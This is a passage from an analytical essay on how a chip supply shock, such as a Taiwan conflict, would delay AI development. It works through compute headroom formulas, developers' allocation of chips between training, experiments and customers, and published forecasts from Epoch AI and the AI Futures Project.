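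Their examples of how much compute this AI might need run from 100,000 silicon wafers, which they think would be easy to make, to a billion, which would be nearly impossible. The 75% covers this whole range. A wafer holds roughly 60 chips the size of an H100, so 100,000 wafers make about 6 million H100e, less than half of what the world had working at the end of 2025. If that low figure is right, an invasion now would not delay this AI for lack of chips, provided that someone could put enough of the existing ones to this use. But the existing stock is a tiny fraction of what the world needs if the high figure is right, and every year of lost production then matters.

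"Enough" here also includes the chips needed to run AI throughout the economy. If the forecast is only about when someone first trains such a system, far fewer chips would be enough, and reallocation could supply a larger share of them.

The 30% chance of derailment is also easy to misuse, because it is the chance of missing a deadline, not the length of a delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if this AI arrived within twenty years, it would probably arrive near the end of that period. A two-year delay could then push it past 2042, while AI expected in 2030 would still arrive ten years before the deadline after the same delay. They advise readers who expect it within five or ten years to use a substantially lower chance of derailment. Replacing the 40% with the superforecasters' five-year risk of 14% lowers the chance of derailment from 30% to about 10%, even if the 75% stays the same.

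Allyn-Feuer and Sanders place a massive expansion of chip production before the avoidance of war in their list of conditions, and each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Their probability of avoiding war therefore assumes that the expansion has already succeeded, which leaves less for a war to delay. But a war over Taiwan would do much of its damage by preventing that expansion. They acknowledge that a different order might make more sense, though they think it matters less for 2043 than for their longer forecast to 2100. Someone who adds a derailment probability to a model that already includes the lost chips can make a similar mistake by counting the same loss twice.

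The direct approach is still useful for covering harm that a compute model leaves out, such as attacks on AI companies. It works best for those effects, with the chips handled separately.

### Conflict in published forecasts

Unlike most AI timeline forecasters, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assign a probability to war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites the AI Futures Project as an example of a group that does not. The project's forecasters adjust their model's output for factors it leaves out, but when the essay appeared, their adjusted forecasts did not mention a conflict.

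Scenarios mention a supply shock, usually as a consequence of AI. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan in response to America's lead in computing. In another scenario, China blockades the island as late as 2034, after American cyberattacks on its AI development. The essay considers it reasonable for people who expected AI to take off in about 2027 to leave out a war unrelated to AI, because one was unlikely to come first. This simplification is harder to defend for forecasts that extend into the 2030s.

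*AI 2027* reports that "sometimes Taiwan gets invaded" in the tabletop exercises its team runs, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies. However, the exercises start from an imagined April 2027 and do not produce a probability that the timeline model could use.

In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues state that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the group had not thought much about these, and some members had assumed there would be none. The older dates therefore probably included no allowance for war.

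They give government action to slow AI as an example of what the new condition excludes. The condition presumably also excludes a blockade of Taiwan, but they do not mention Taiwan or war. They discuss other reasons for later dates, including shortages of training data and mistakes in the model.

The gap matters even on their fairly short timelines. Halstead gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which leaves a 40% chance that it comes later or never. Traders on Manifold had put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 37%. The 40% and 37% can't simply be multiplied, because a war would itself delay the Automated Coder, but neither is small. The essay asked forecasters to estimate how likely such shocks are, but the update doesn't include an estimate.

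## How the choice of shocked quantity changes the delay

Suppose an AI with a given ability needs a training run of a certain size, and this size stays fixed because algorithms do not improve. The delay from a chip supply shock is then the extra time before someone can complete a run that large. The same three-year outage can give a delay of zero or the full three years, depending on whether the modeller applies the shock to the largest training run or to the world's stock of chips.

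### The headroom formula

*Headroom* is how long the largest run can stay on its growth trend, with the global stock frozen, before it reaches its share ceiling. If the run starts with a share s of the stock and grows by a factor of g each year, its share after t years is s × g^t. Setting this equal to the ceiling c and solving for t gives:

headroom = ln(c / s) / ln(g)

The formula assumes that run length and utilisation stay the same, so a run with five times the FLOP needs five times the H100e.

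If the run share is 1%, the ceiling is 25% and runs grow 5× a year, the share can rise 25-fold, which gives two years of headroom at that rate. These round numbers are illustrative, not a published forecast. The ceiling is generous, since it is close to the high run-share ceiling of 24%, which a developer could reach only if the American government pooled chips for it.

Errors in the shares matter less than they might seem to because of the logarithm. Doubling the ceiling or halving the starting share adds only about five months.

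### Three ways to enter a three-year outage

Suppose also that the stock normally grows 3× a year, stays frozen for three years and then grows 3× a year again.

The simplest way to model the shock is to assume that the largest run stops growing whenever the chip stock does. The run then stays the same size for three years before growing again at its old rate, so it reaches every remaining compute target three years late. This assumption is implicit in a model that gives training a preset percentage of the world's compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), for example, starts from a forecast of the total stock and splits it between training and other uses, drawing on Dean's estimates that training's share falls from 30% to 20% during 2027. If a user froze the stock at the start of 2027 but kept those percentages, training compute would fall by a third during the year. Developers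 facing a shortage could well give training a larger share instead.

If a modeller instead leaves the run's growth trend unchanged because the run uses so little of the stock, no target is delayed, but the run would run out of chips after about 2.9 years, even if it could use every chip in the world. It starts at 1% of the stock and would be 125 times larger after three years, when it would need 125% of the world's chips.

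The third choice is to freeze the stock and let the run grow until it reaches the ceiling. The run grows 5× a year for two years, by which time it uses 25% of the stock. It then stays the same size for a year, until deliveries resume. After that it can grow no faster than the stock, which grows 3× a year.

| Distance of the target without a shock | Run needed, as a multiple of the first | Delay if the run freezes | Delay if the run's trend continues | Delay if only the ceiling limits the run |
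|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 3 years | none | none |
| 2 years | 25 | 3 years | none | none |
| Just over 2 years | just over 25 | 3 years | none | 1 year |
| 3 years | 125 | 3 years | none | 1.5 years |
| 4 years | 625 | 3 years | none | 1.9 years |
| 5 years | 3,125 | 3 years | none | 2.4 years |
| 6.3 years or more | 25,000 or more | 3 years | none | 3 years |

In the last column, the delay jumps from nothing to a year for targets just over two years away because the run stops growing between the second and third years. It then increases with distance because the run grows 3× a year after the outage, whereas without the shock it would still have been growing 5×. For targets beyond the headroom, the delay is:

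delay = L − H + (D − H) × (k − 1)

Here L is the outage length, H is the headroom, D is the target's distance without the shock, and k is ln(run growth) / ln(stock growth), which is 1.465 in the example. If the result is negative, there is no delay. The delay never exceeds L.

Reallocation makes no difference to the delay for distant targets, because the run would have reached the ceiling of 25% of the stock even without a shock. Its share would have risen by two thirds each year and reached the ceiling after 6.3 years, and from then on the run would have grown only as fast as the stock. For any target beyond that point, the run uses 25% of the stock with or without the shock, so when the shock puts the stock three years behind, the run is three years behind too. By taking chips from others during the outage, the developer only raises its share sooner than it otherwise would have.

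*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also finds longer delays for more distant targets. It forecasts AI's *time horizon*, the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. In the paper's model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of a developer's total compute for research and training, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

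In a forecast based on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, compute growth slows from about 2028, and AI that succeeds at one-month tasks 50% of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that succeeds 80% of the time, the delay is seven years, because more of the required progress falls in the slow period.

Their delays keep increasing with distance because compute growth never recovers, while the delay from an outage levels off. Their model also slows algorithmic progress along with compute. If a user froze the developer's compute for three years, the model's main equation would keep the time horizon from growing for three years, the same result as freezing the run.

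### Other outage lengths and ceilings

A shock that destroyed fabs might cause an outage of about three years. Epoch AI estimates that companies need about two years to upgrade an existing fab substantially, including 12–18 months of waiting for the machines. A new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, including permits.

If the outage lasts only one year, targets up to about 4.2 years away are not delayed. The outage ends before the run reaches its ceiling of 25% of the stock. At that point the run uses 5% of the stock, instead of the 1.7% it would have used without the outage. The run then continues on its trend and reaches the ceiling after 4.2 years instead of 6.3. Targets 6.3 or more years away are delayed by the full year.

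Rivals might need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, which is between these cases. An outage of that length does not delay targets up to 2.7 years away, but it delays a target four years away by about seven months. A five-year outage delays the same target by 3.9 years, so reallocation hardly helps.

The next table repeats the calculation with lower and higher ceilings.

| Share ceiling | Headroom | Targets that do not slip, 1-year outage | Delay of a target 4 years away, 1-year outage | Delay of a target 4 years away, 3-year outage | Distance at which the full delay applies |
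|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | up to 2.4 years away | 0.8 years | 2.8 years | 4.5 years |
| 25% | 2.0 years | up to 4.2 years away | none | 1.9 years | 6.3 years |
| 50% | 2.4 years | up to 5.5 years away | none | 1.3 years | 7.7 years |

A ceiling of 50% of the global stock is hard to imagine, since a single run would need about two thirds of all the AI chips in the United States. Even so, it gives only five months more headroom than a ceiling of 25%. With a ceiling of 10%, a three-year outage delays a target four years away by nearly as much as if the largest run itself had stopped growing.

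### The largest run's starting share

The 1% starting share is also uncertain. By the end of 2026, the true share could be as low as 0.35% if no training run has been larger than Grok 4's, or nearly 4% if runs have stayed on trend. The table gives the headroom in years for all three starting shares, using the low, middle and high run-share ceilings.

| Run share at the end of 2026 | Ceiling of 6% | Ceiling of 15% | Ceiling of 24% |
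|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 4% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

With the middle ceiling and a run that has stayed on trend, the headroom is about ten months, less than half of what the example assumes. The top row gives more headroom, but it assumes that no run has been larger than Grok 4's. If so, runs have not been growing 5× a year, and there is less reason to expect them to grow that fast during an outage.

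### A later shock

Even without a shock, the normal rise in the run share reduces the headroom by ln(5/3) / ln(5) = 0.32 years, or about four months, each year. In the example, if a shock hit three years from now, the run share would be 4.6% and the headroom would be about one year instead of two. After 6.3 years there would be no headroom left, and freezing the stock would cause the same delay as freezing the run.

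A later shock limits the largest training run sooner after the outage begins, but it does not necessarily delay a given target more. With a three-year outage, a training run size that would otherwise be reached in five years is delayed by 2.4 years, whether the shock comes now or in three years. In both cases, the largest run reaches the limit set by the chip stock before it reaches the target size, and the stock has lost the same three years of growth.

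The date of the shock does matter for a target four years away. A shock now delays the target by 1.9 years, but a shock in three years causes no delay, because the developer can finish the run just before it reaches the ceiling. A forecaster who thinks a war is most likely around 2030 should therefore expect little delay to a target in 2029 or 2030, but a delay close to the length of the outage for a target in 2034.

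### Headroom for a whole fleet

The same formula works for a developer's whole fleet, using the fleet's share, ceiling and growth rate. The result is usually shorter because fleets start with a larger share. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet held 11% of the working stock and was growing 4× a year, which gave it seven months of headroom under a fleet-share ceiling of 25% and eleven months under a ceiling of 40%.

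In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading developers' combined share of the global AI chip stock takes five years to rise from 20% to about 80% while deliveries continue. If the stock were frozen and their fleets kept growing 4× a year, the same rise would take one year.

Epoch AI calls the illustration naive and warns that the two companies may find it very difficult and expensive to keep raising their share, and that the headroom would run out sooner if four or five developers were growing this fast. The assumed growth rate still looks reasonable. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that spending on computing was growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. The amount of computing each dollar buys in AI chips has also grown by about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

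Once the two companies could no longer increase their share of the world's AI chips, they could sustain 4× growth only if the world built chips faster. Epoch AI estimates that annual spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks that would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. If a shock came at that stage, the companies could not offset it by taking a larger share, but chip supply might already have been limiting the leading developers.

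Developers can also enlarge a run by using more of their own chips for it. In 2025, Epoch AI expected growth in developers' stocks of chips to slow, because larger data centres and fabs take longer to build. But it thought developers might still increase training compute 5× a year for another one to two years by using a larger fraction of their compute for training.

This judgement assumes that fleets keep growing. If a developer's fleet triples each year and its largest run grows 5×, the run's share of the fleet must rise by two thirds a year, or 2.8-fold over two years. If the fleet stops growing, a 2.8-fold rise supports 5× annual growth for less than eight months, and the one-year estimate shrinks to about four months. Using "one to two years" as the headroom after a chip supply shock would therefore greatly overstate what a developer could do with its own chips. Part of the one to two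 years has also passed, and no public figures for recent runs show how much of the headroom developers have used.

### How fast the share can rise

The formula accounts for how far the share can rise, but it assumes that the developer can raise it quickly enough. No new chips arrive during an outage, so all of the 5× annual growth has to come from raising the share.

A fivefold rise in one year may be too fast. At the two growth rates in Davidson's takeoff model, that rise takes 1.5 or 2.3 years. A target one year away would then slip by about six months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one, even though it is well within the two years of headroom.

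Davidson's rates describe companies and governments responding to AI's economic value, and a wartime government might act faster. But leases, court cases and preparation for larger runs would still take time. "No delay" is therefore the best case for nearby targets. It is most plausible if the developer already controls the chips it needs, for example if Google reassigned its own chips.

### Surviving factories and failing chips

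Surviving production and chip failures both change the size of the stock when normal growth resumes. If the stock at the end of the outage is K times its original size, then at a normal growth rate of 3×, the delay to distant targets is:

delay = L − ln(K) / ln(3)

The table applies this to a three-year outage with a share ceiling of 25%, assuming the stock tripled in the year before the shock.

| During the outage | Stock after three years | Headroom | Delay of a target 4 years away | Delay of targets over 6.3 years away |
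|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries continue at the previous year's volume | 300% | 2.6 years | 0.9 years | 2.0 years |
| Half of that volume | 200% | 2.4 years | 1.3 years | 2.4 years |
| A tenth of that volume | 120% | 2.1 years | 1.8 years | 2.8 years |
| No deliveries, no chips fail | 100% | 2.0 years | 1.9 years | 3.0 years |
| No deliveries, chips last five years on average | 76% | 1.9 years | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
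| No deliveries, failure rate of 0.3 a year | 41% | 1.7 years | 2.8 years | 3.8 years |

The top row shows how much the old trend depends on factories producing more every year. If factories kept running but stopped increasing output for three years, distant targets would still be delayed by two years. Preserving half the world's production shortens the delay to distant targets by only about seven months.

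The evidence on chip failures is thin. The failure rate of 0.3 a year comes from *GATE* (2025), which based it on a study of the 18,688 GPUs in Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Those GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, though replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer. Newer hardware may fail less often. Meta recorded 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or one failure per GPU every nine years. At that rate, 72% of the stock would be left after three years.

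Some of these failures were probably temporary or repairable, so both figures may understate how long chips last. Epoch AI uses them as rough bounds when estimating the stock of Nvidia chips, and assumes a mean life of five years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. On this assumption, failures shorten the headroom by less than a month, since most chips would still be new when the outage began. Their main effect is to delay distant targets by a further three months.

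Developers also have to keep some chips in reserve to cover failures. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) analyses two and a half years of errors on Delta, a research system with A100 and H100 GPUs. It projects that larger systems would need 5–20% more capacity than their jobs require. Setting aside a fifth of the available chips would lower a 25% ceiling to 20% and reduce the headroom by less than two months.

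A slow recovery could matter more than failures. The calculations so far assume that the stock starts tripling again as soon as the outage ends. If factories instead deliver only as much in the first year after the outage as they did in the year before it, and deliveries then triple each year, the stock would end up about a year further behind. A three-year outage would then delay distant targets by nearly four years, so the delay can exceed the length of the outage.

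### Different growth rates

The growth rates are uncertain too. The stock may now be growing closer to 2.5× a year than 3×, and the 5× trend for training runs may also be slowing.

Part of that trend came from longer training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months (about 2.5× a year), while the largest training runs grew 4–5× a year. Epoch AI estimates that training time for leading language models has increased about 1.4× a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Developers would then have to add chips faster or accept growth in training compute of about 3.6× a year instead of 5×.

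The table shows how these possibilities change the results, with a starting share of 1% and a ceiling of 25%.

| Yearly growth of runs | Yearly growth of the stock | Headroom | Targets that do not slip, 1-year outage | Delay of a target 4 years away, 3-year outage | Distance at which the full delay applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 2.0 years | up to 4.2 years away | 1.9 years | 6.3 years |
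| 5× | 2.5× | 2.0 years | up to 3.3 years away | 2.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 4× | 3× | 2.3 years | up to 7.4 years away | 1.1 years | 11 years |
| 3.6× | 3× | 2.5 years | up to 12 years away | 0.7 years | 18 years |

Slower growth in the stock of AI chips doesn't change the headroom, because the headroom calculation holds the stock fixed. But it does make the largest training run reach its ceiling sooner even without a shock. Each shock-free year uses up about five months of headroom instead of four, and the full delay applies to nearer targets.

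The delay looks much smaller when runs grow more slowly, partly because targets are defined by how many years away they are. A target four years away means a run 625 times as large if runs grow 5× a year, but only 256 times as large if they grow 4×. Without the shock, a run 625 times as large would take 4.0 years at 5× growth, 4.6 years at 4× and 5.0 years at 3.6×. With the three-year outage, it takes 5.9 years in every case, because the size of the stock and the ceiling determine the date. The delay is shorter with slower growth because the run would have been later even without the shock.

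## What happens to experiments and deployment when one run takes more chips

A developer that enlarges its biggest training run without getting more chips has to take them from its other work, including the experiments that improve its algorithms, the AI agents that do some of its research and the services that bring in its revenue. The delays calculated so far do not include these losses, because the calculations assume that algorithms do not improve and that an AI of a given ability needs only a run of a given size. If progress depends on all of a developer's chips, the developer could keep the size of its largest run on trend through an outage and its progress could still slow considerably.

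### How developers divide their compute

Final training runs, which produce the models a company releases, use only a small part of its research compute. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic training data, trial runs and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated this split for three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs |
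|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final runs from each model's FLOP, a range of utilisation rates and a rental price of roughly $1.50–3.00 per GPU-hour. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, final runs would make up about 12% of MiniMax's research spending, though that is a lower bound.

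The percentages are shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai, which are behind the leaders, both still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying what works has not removed the need for experiments. Copying may still reduce the number of experiments they need. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

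These small shares are compatible with Grok 4's use of about 60% of xAI's fleet, because a run lasts only part of the year. A run that takes 60% of a fleet for 100 days uses about 16% of the fleet's chip time over a full year. A developer can therefore make room for a big run by postponing experiments for a few months. During a long outage, if runs kept growing on trend, it would have to cancel experiments.

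Research as a whole takes up most of Anthropic's computing. Tom's Hardware calculates from the company's prospectus that training, research and internal use made up at least 66% of its computing bill in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier. The share for serving paying customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27%, even though revenue grew fourteenfold. Anthropic also says that customers consistently wanted more computing than it had, so its research was already using chips that could have served paying customers. Epoch AI cites reports that training models accounted for $4.1 billion of Anthropic's roughly $9.7 billion in total expenses in 2025.

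Better figures may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies log the GPU-hours of every workload so that auditors can check the totals. They want to slow AI development by moving chips away from research that makes AI more capable. In their example, that research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. The logs would also show whether a developer was cutting experiments to enlarge a run.

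### What a growing run leaves for other research

Suppose a developer has 12% of the world's chips. It uses 4% to serve customers, 1% for its largest run and 7% for other research. The global stock then stops growing, but the run keeps growing 5× a year on the developer's own chips. After a year the run needs 5% of the global stock, which leaves 3% for other research. After fifteen and a half months it needs the full 8% that the developer doesn't use to serve customers, and other experiments stop.

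The loss is larger compared with the developer's plans. If its fleet would have grown 4× in the year without a shock, other research would have had 27% of the original stock. The table shows the position after one year, with a third of the fleet's chips still used to serve customers. All figures are percentages of the stock at the start of the outage.

| Case | Fleet | Serving customers | Largest run | Other research |
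|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 48 | 16 | 5 | 27 |
| Frozen stock, fleet keeps its 12% | 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Frozen stock, fleet reaches 25% | 25 | 8 | 5 | 12 |
| Frozen stock, fleet reaches 40% | 40 | 13 | 5 | 22 |

The largest run is the same size in all four cases, so a forecaster who tracked only that run would find no delay. But a developer that keeps its 12% share of the chip stock has a ninth of the chips it had planned to use for other research. That fraction rises to a little under half if the developer's share reaches 25%, and to about four fifths at 40%.

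To keep everything on trend, the developer would have to keep its whole fleet growing. The headroom formula gives:

fleet headroom = ln(50% / 12%) / ln(4) ≈ 1.0 year

This is half the two years of headroom the largest run had in the earlier example. It is also optimistic, because 50% exceeds even the high fleet-share ceiling of 40%.

The 4× annual growth rate is close to Anthropic's recent rate. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At OpenAI's slower rate of 3× a year, a fleet would take 1.3 years to go from 12% to 50%.

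### If compute stops growing in 2027 or 2029

How much losing experiments slows AI progress depends on how much they would have improved algorithms. An exercise with an unreleased version of the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's parameters, modeled a permanent halt to growth in a leading project's training and experiment compute. The table shows when the Automated Coder arrives and how much longer it takes to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

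| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder | Further time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

If compute growth stops in 2027 instead of 2029, the Automated Coder arrives about eight years later. In both cases the project keeps all the compute it already has. In 2027 the project is about three years from the Automated Coder if growth continues, but twelve if growth stops. By 2029, after two more years of growth, it is about 1.2 years away if growth continues and 2.2 if it stops.

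A simpler calculation helps explain why progress becomes four times slower after the 2027 halt. Experiment compute is growing about 3× a year and the number of human researchers about 2×, though the forecasters expect both rates to fall by 2030. *Research effort* is the model's measure of how much useful research a project does. The forecasters estimate from interviews and surveys that ten times as much experiment compute multiplies research effort by about 2.5, while a hundred times as many people multiplies it by only two or three. Growth in experiment compute therefore adds roughly 30–55% a year to research effort, and growth in staff adds 10–20%. About 70% of the growth in research effort comes from compute.

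If compute stops growing, research effort keeps growing at about 30% of its usual rate. Software progress hardly slows at first, because the project can still run as many experiments as before. It falls further behind each year because the project can't add experiments as it normally would. Over the first twelve years, software progress averages about half its normal speed. The project also loses the direct gains from larger training runs, which normally supply roughly half of overall progress, so overall progress falls to about a quarter of its original speed.

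This explanation leaves out AI's contribution to research. Automated programmers would partly replace missing staff, but they would also make compute for experiments a tighter limit. In the model, extra coding labour alone can raise research effort at most fifteenfold. The simpler calculation assumes that these effects roughly cancel, which is a guess.

The exercise is harsher than a chip supply shock because the project cannot take chips from anyone else and its compute never grows again. The nine-year delay applies only to a permanent halt in compute growth. If compute instead stayed flat for three years and then followed its old path three years late, the Automated Coder should slip by at most three years, since the researchers would have had the extra time to improve their software.

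In a very long outage, reallocating chips could shorten the delay by several years. If the stock froze at the start of 2027 and the project kept its fleet growing for another year by taking chips from others, its position would resemble a halt at the start of 2028. The exercise did not include that date, but the delay would presumably fall between the nine years for a 2027 halt and the one year for a 2029 halt.

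### If a developer's compute grows more slowly

The seven-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues found for one-month tasks at 80% reliability comes from slower growth in OpenAI's compute. They forecast that this growth will slow from about 2028 and then continue at the rate the company projects for 2029–2030. They also assume that the amount of compute a dollar buys will keep growing at its historical pace, which would not happen in a chip shortage.

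They also assume that only experiment compute limits progress on algorithms, so extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. This rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI researchers improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. If one is possible, their forecast holds only until it begins, after which a frozen chip stock might cause much less delay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a similar idea, AI that improves AI, as Anthropic's core business plan.

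Their equations also make it possible to estimate what happens when a developer protects its largest run but not its experiments. Before they simplify it, the main relationship is:

growth of time horizon ∝ growth of training compute + r × growth of experiment compute

The parameter r measures how strongly algorithms respond to experiments, and an estimate for OpenAI is about 0.95. Suppose training and experiment compute normally grow at the same rate. If the developer keeps training compute growing on trend but holds experiment compute at its current level, the time horizon grows at 1 / 1.95, or about 51%, of its normal rate.

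Whitfill and colleagues also give a version that includes human researchers and puts less weight on experiments. If training compute grows 5× a year and staff numbers grow 1.6×, holding experiments at their current level leaves about 80% of normal growth. Across the two versions, moving chips to the largest run preserves about half to 80% of normal growth, as long as the developer doesn't have to cut experiments below their current level.

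These are long-run rates, and progress would be faster just after the freeze. The relationship also gives the wrong result when experiment compute shrinks, as it does for the developer that keeps only 12% of the stock. It implies that the developer's algorithms would get worse, but they would only improve more slowly.

The evidence for the link between training compute and time horizon is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families in which models of different sizes use nearly the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with compute at a fairly steady rate over about four orders of magnitude, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. If returns to compute are diminishing, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability would be seven years instead of two.

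### If a developer loses nine tenths of its research compute

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI automates AI research and improves rapidly. In a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a tenfold cut in research compute during takeoff makes the rest of takeoff last about six times as long in the median simulation, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The cut applies equally to experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. If it comes two years before the Automated Coder milestone, the median is about five times.

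Earlier models handle such a sudden cut poorly because they calculate effective compute by multiplying all the training compute a developer has ever used by its current software efficiency. Suppose a developer has used 100 units of training compute at an efficiency of 1. It would normally use 60 more over the next year, but it loses nine tenths of its chips and uses only 6. Meanwhile, a new algorithm doubles the efficiency of any training done from then on. There are three ways to calculate the developer's effective compute at the end of the year.

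| Calculation | Effective compute |
|---|---|
| Cut past training to a tenth, then apply the new algorithm to everything: (10 + 6) × 2 | 32 |
| Keep past training, then apply the new algorithm to everything: (100 + 6) × 2 | 212 |
| Keep past training and apply the new algorithm only to new training: 100 + (6 × 2) | 112 |

The result of 32 is too low because the developer still has the model it trained before the cut, and 212 is too high because a new algorithm does not improve training that has already happened. The modified model uses the method that gives 112, which reduces how fast the developer can add to its training but does not change the training it has already done.

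The size of the slowdown follows from a short derivation. Let E be effective compute, T the training compute used each year and S software efficiency:

yearly increase in E = T × S

Research effort R improves software, but further improvements become harder to find as S rises:

growth rate of S = R / S^b

A larger b means ideas get harder to find more quickly. A tenfold cut reduces T by a factor of 10 but R by a smaller factor, f, because research does not depend entirely on compute.

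Progress initially becomes ten times slower, then partly recovers as software improves. If T stays constant after the cut, E eventually grows at the same rate as S. Calling that rate g:

T × S / E = g, so S = g × E / T

Now compare this developer with one that also has constant compute but suffered no cut, when both have reached the same E. Let N be the factor by which the cut slows progress. The first developer has a tenth of the T and a growth rate N times lower, so its software must be 10/N times better to reach the same E. Better software makes the next improvement harder, so:

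N = f × (10/N)^b

Solving for N gives:

N = f^(1/(1+b)) × 10^(b/(1+b))

The slowdown equals f when b is zero and approaches the full factor of ten as b grows. With f = 2.5, progress is five times slower at b = 1 and about six times slower at b = 1.7. The width of the published interval comes mostly from uncertainty about how fast software is improving now.

The model treats AI development as one continuous training run. Developers sometimes have to train a new AI system from scratch, which would take much longer with a tenth of the chips, so the true slowdown is probably somewhat larger than the model estimates.

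The sixfold figure compares two developers whose compute has stopped growing, only one of which has also had its compute cut. A developer that keeps its fleet during an outage matches the one without the cut, so the figure does not apply to it. A rival that lost nine tenths of its research chips to the leader would match the one with the cut.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of what the leader gains. The derivation assumes that research effort responds to compute at a constant rate, so N is the change in compute raised to a fixed exponent. If a tenfold cut makes progress six times slower, that exponent is 0.78. The table applies this exponent to other changes in compute, with ranges based on the 80% interval.

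| Research compute, relative to a frozen fleet | Speed of progress, relative to a frozen fleet |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.17 (0.13–0.29) |
| Half | 0.58 (0.54–0.69) |
| 2.1 times (fleet share rises from 12% to 25%) | 1.8 (1.5–1.9) |
| 3.3 times (fleet share rises from 12% to 40%) | 2.6 (1.9–3.0) |

The simulations did not cover increases, so applying the formula to them is an extrapolation from cuts. The formula also does not cover moving chips from experiments to the largest run, because the model keeps the division of research compute fixed.

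### What a developer loses by serving fewer customers

A developer could also protect its research by serving fewer customers. For Anthropic, this would be expensive and achieve little. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on computing for paying customers and earned $16.3 billion in revenue. Moving all of that computing to research would have been equivalent to less than three months of growth at 4× a year.

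During an outage, a developer would be more likely to raise prices and serve fewer people. Demand already exceeds Anthropic's capacity, so its revenue would probably fall by less than its customers' usage. The remaining revenue would help pay for research, but the wider economy would get less use out of AI.

Measuring capacity in H100e may understate the loss to customers. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If a one-year outage stopped growth that would otherwise have continued at those rates, computing capacity would end the year at 38% of its trend and agent capacity at 22%. Newer chips with faster memory probably explain much of the difference between the two growth rates. Any gains from better software would continue during an outage, so 22% may be too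 low. Part of this loss would fall on research, because automated researchers and reinforcement learning also depend on running models quickly.

### Whether other users' chips and public money could make up the loss

The strongest reply to these concerns is that a developer can enlarge its whole fleet with chips taken from other users instead of cutting its own experiments. By Epoch AI's estimate, the five largest fleets probably held under half of the working stock, so there are enough chips to do this.

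With the stock frozen at 16 million H100e, a developer would need another 5.8 million H100e to raise its fleet's share of the stock from 12% to 48% in a year, nearly as many as all five developers' fleets combined. To keep only its largest run on trend for that year, it would need another 4% of the stock, or 640,000 H100e. Transfers on the scale of the Colossus 1 lease could support the run but would do little for experiments and deployment.

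Money is a smaller obstacle. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, by Mowshowitz's count. At its third-quarter rate of computing spending, about $40 billion a year, that would last more than three years with no revenue, ignoring other costs and changes in chip prices.

A government could pay for longer. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's yearly computing bill is about a sixth of that quarterly total. Over the first nine months of the year, the five companies' investments equalled 2.3% of American GDP, a much larger share than the Manhattan Project or Apollo programme. If chips stopped arriving, the companies could not spend much of this money as planned, and a government could borrow or tax some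 of it to fund a training run that earned nothing.

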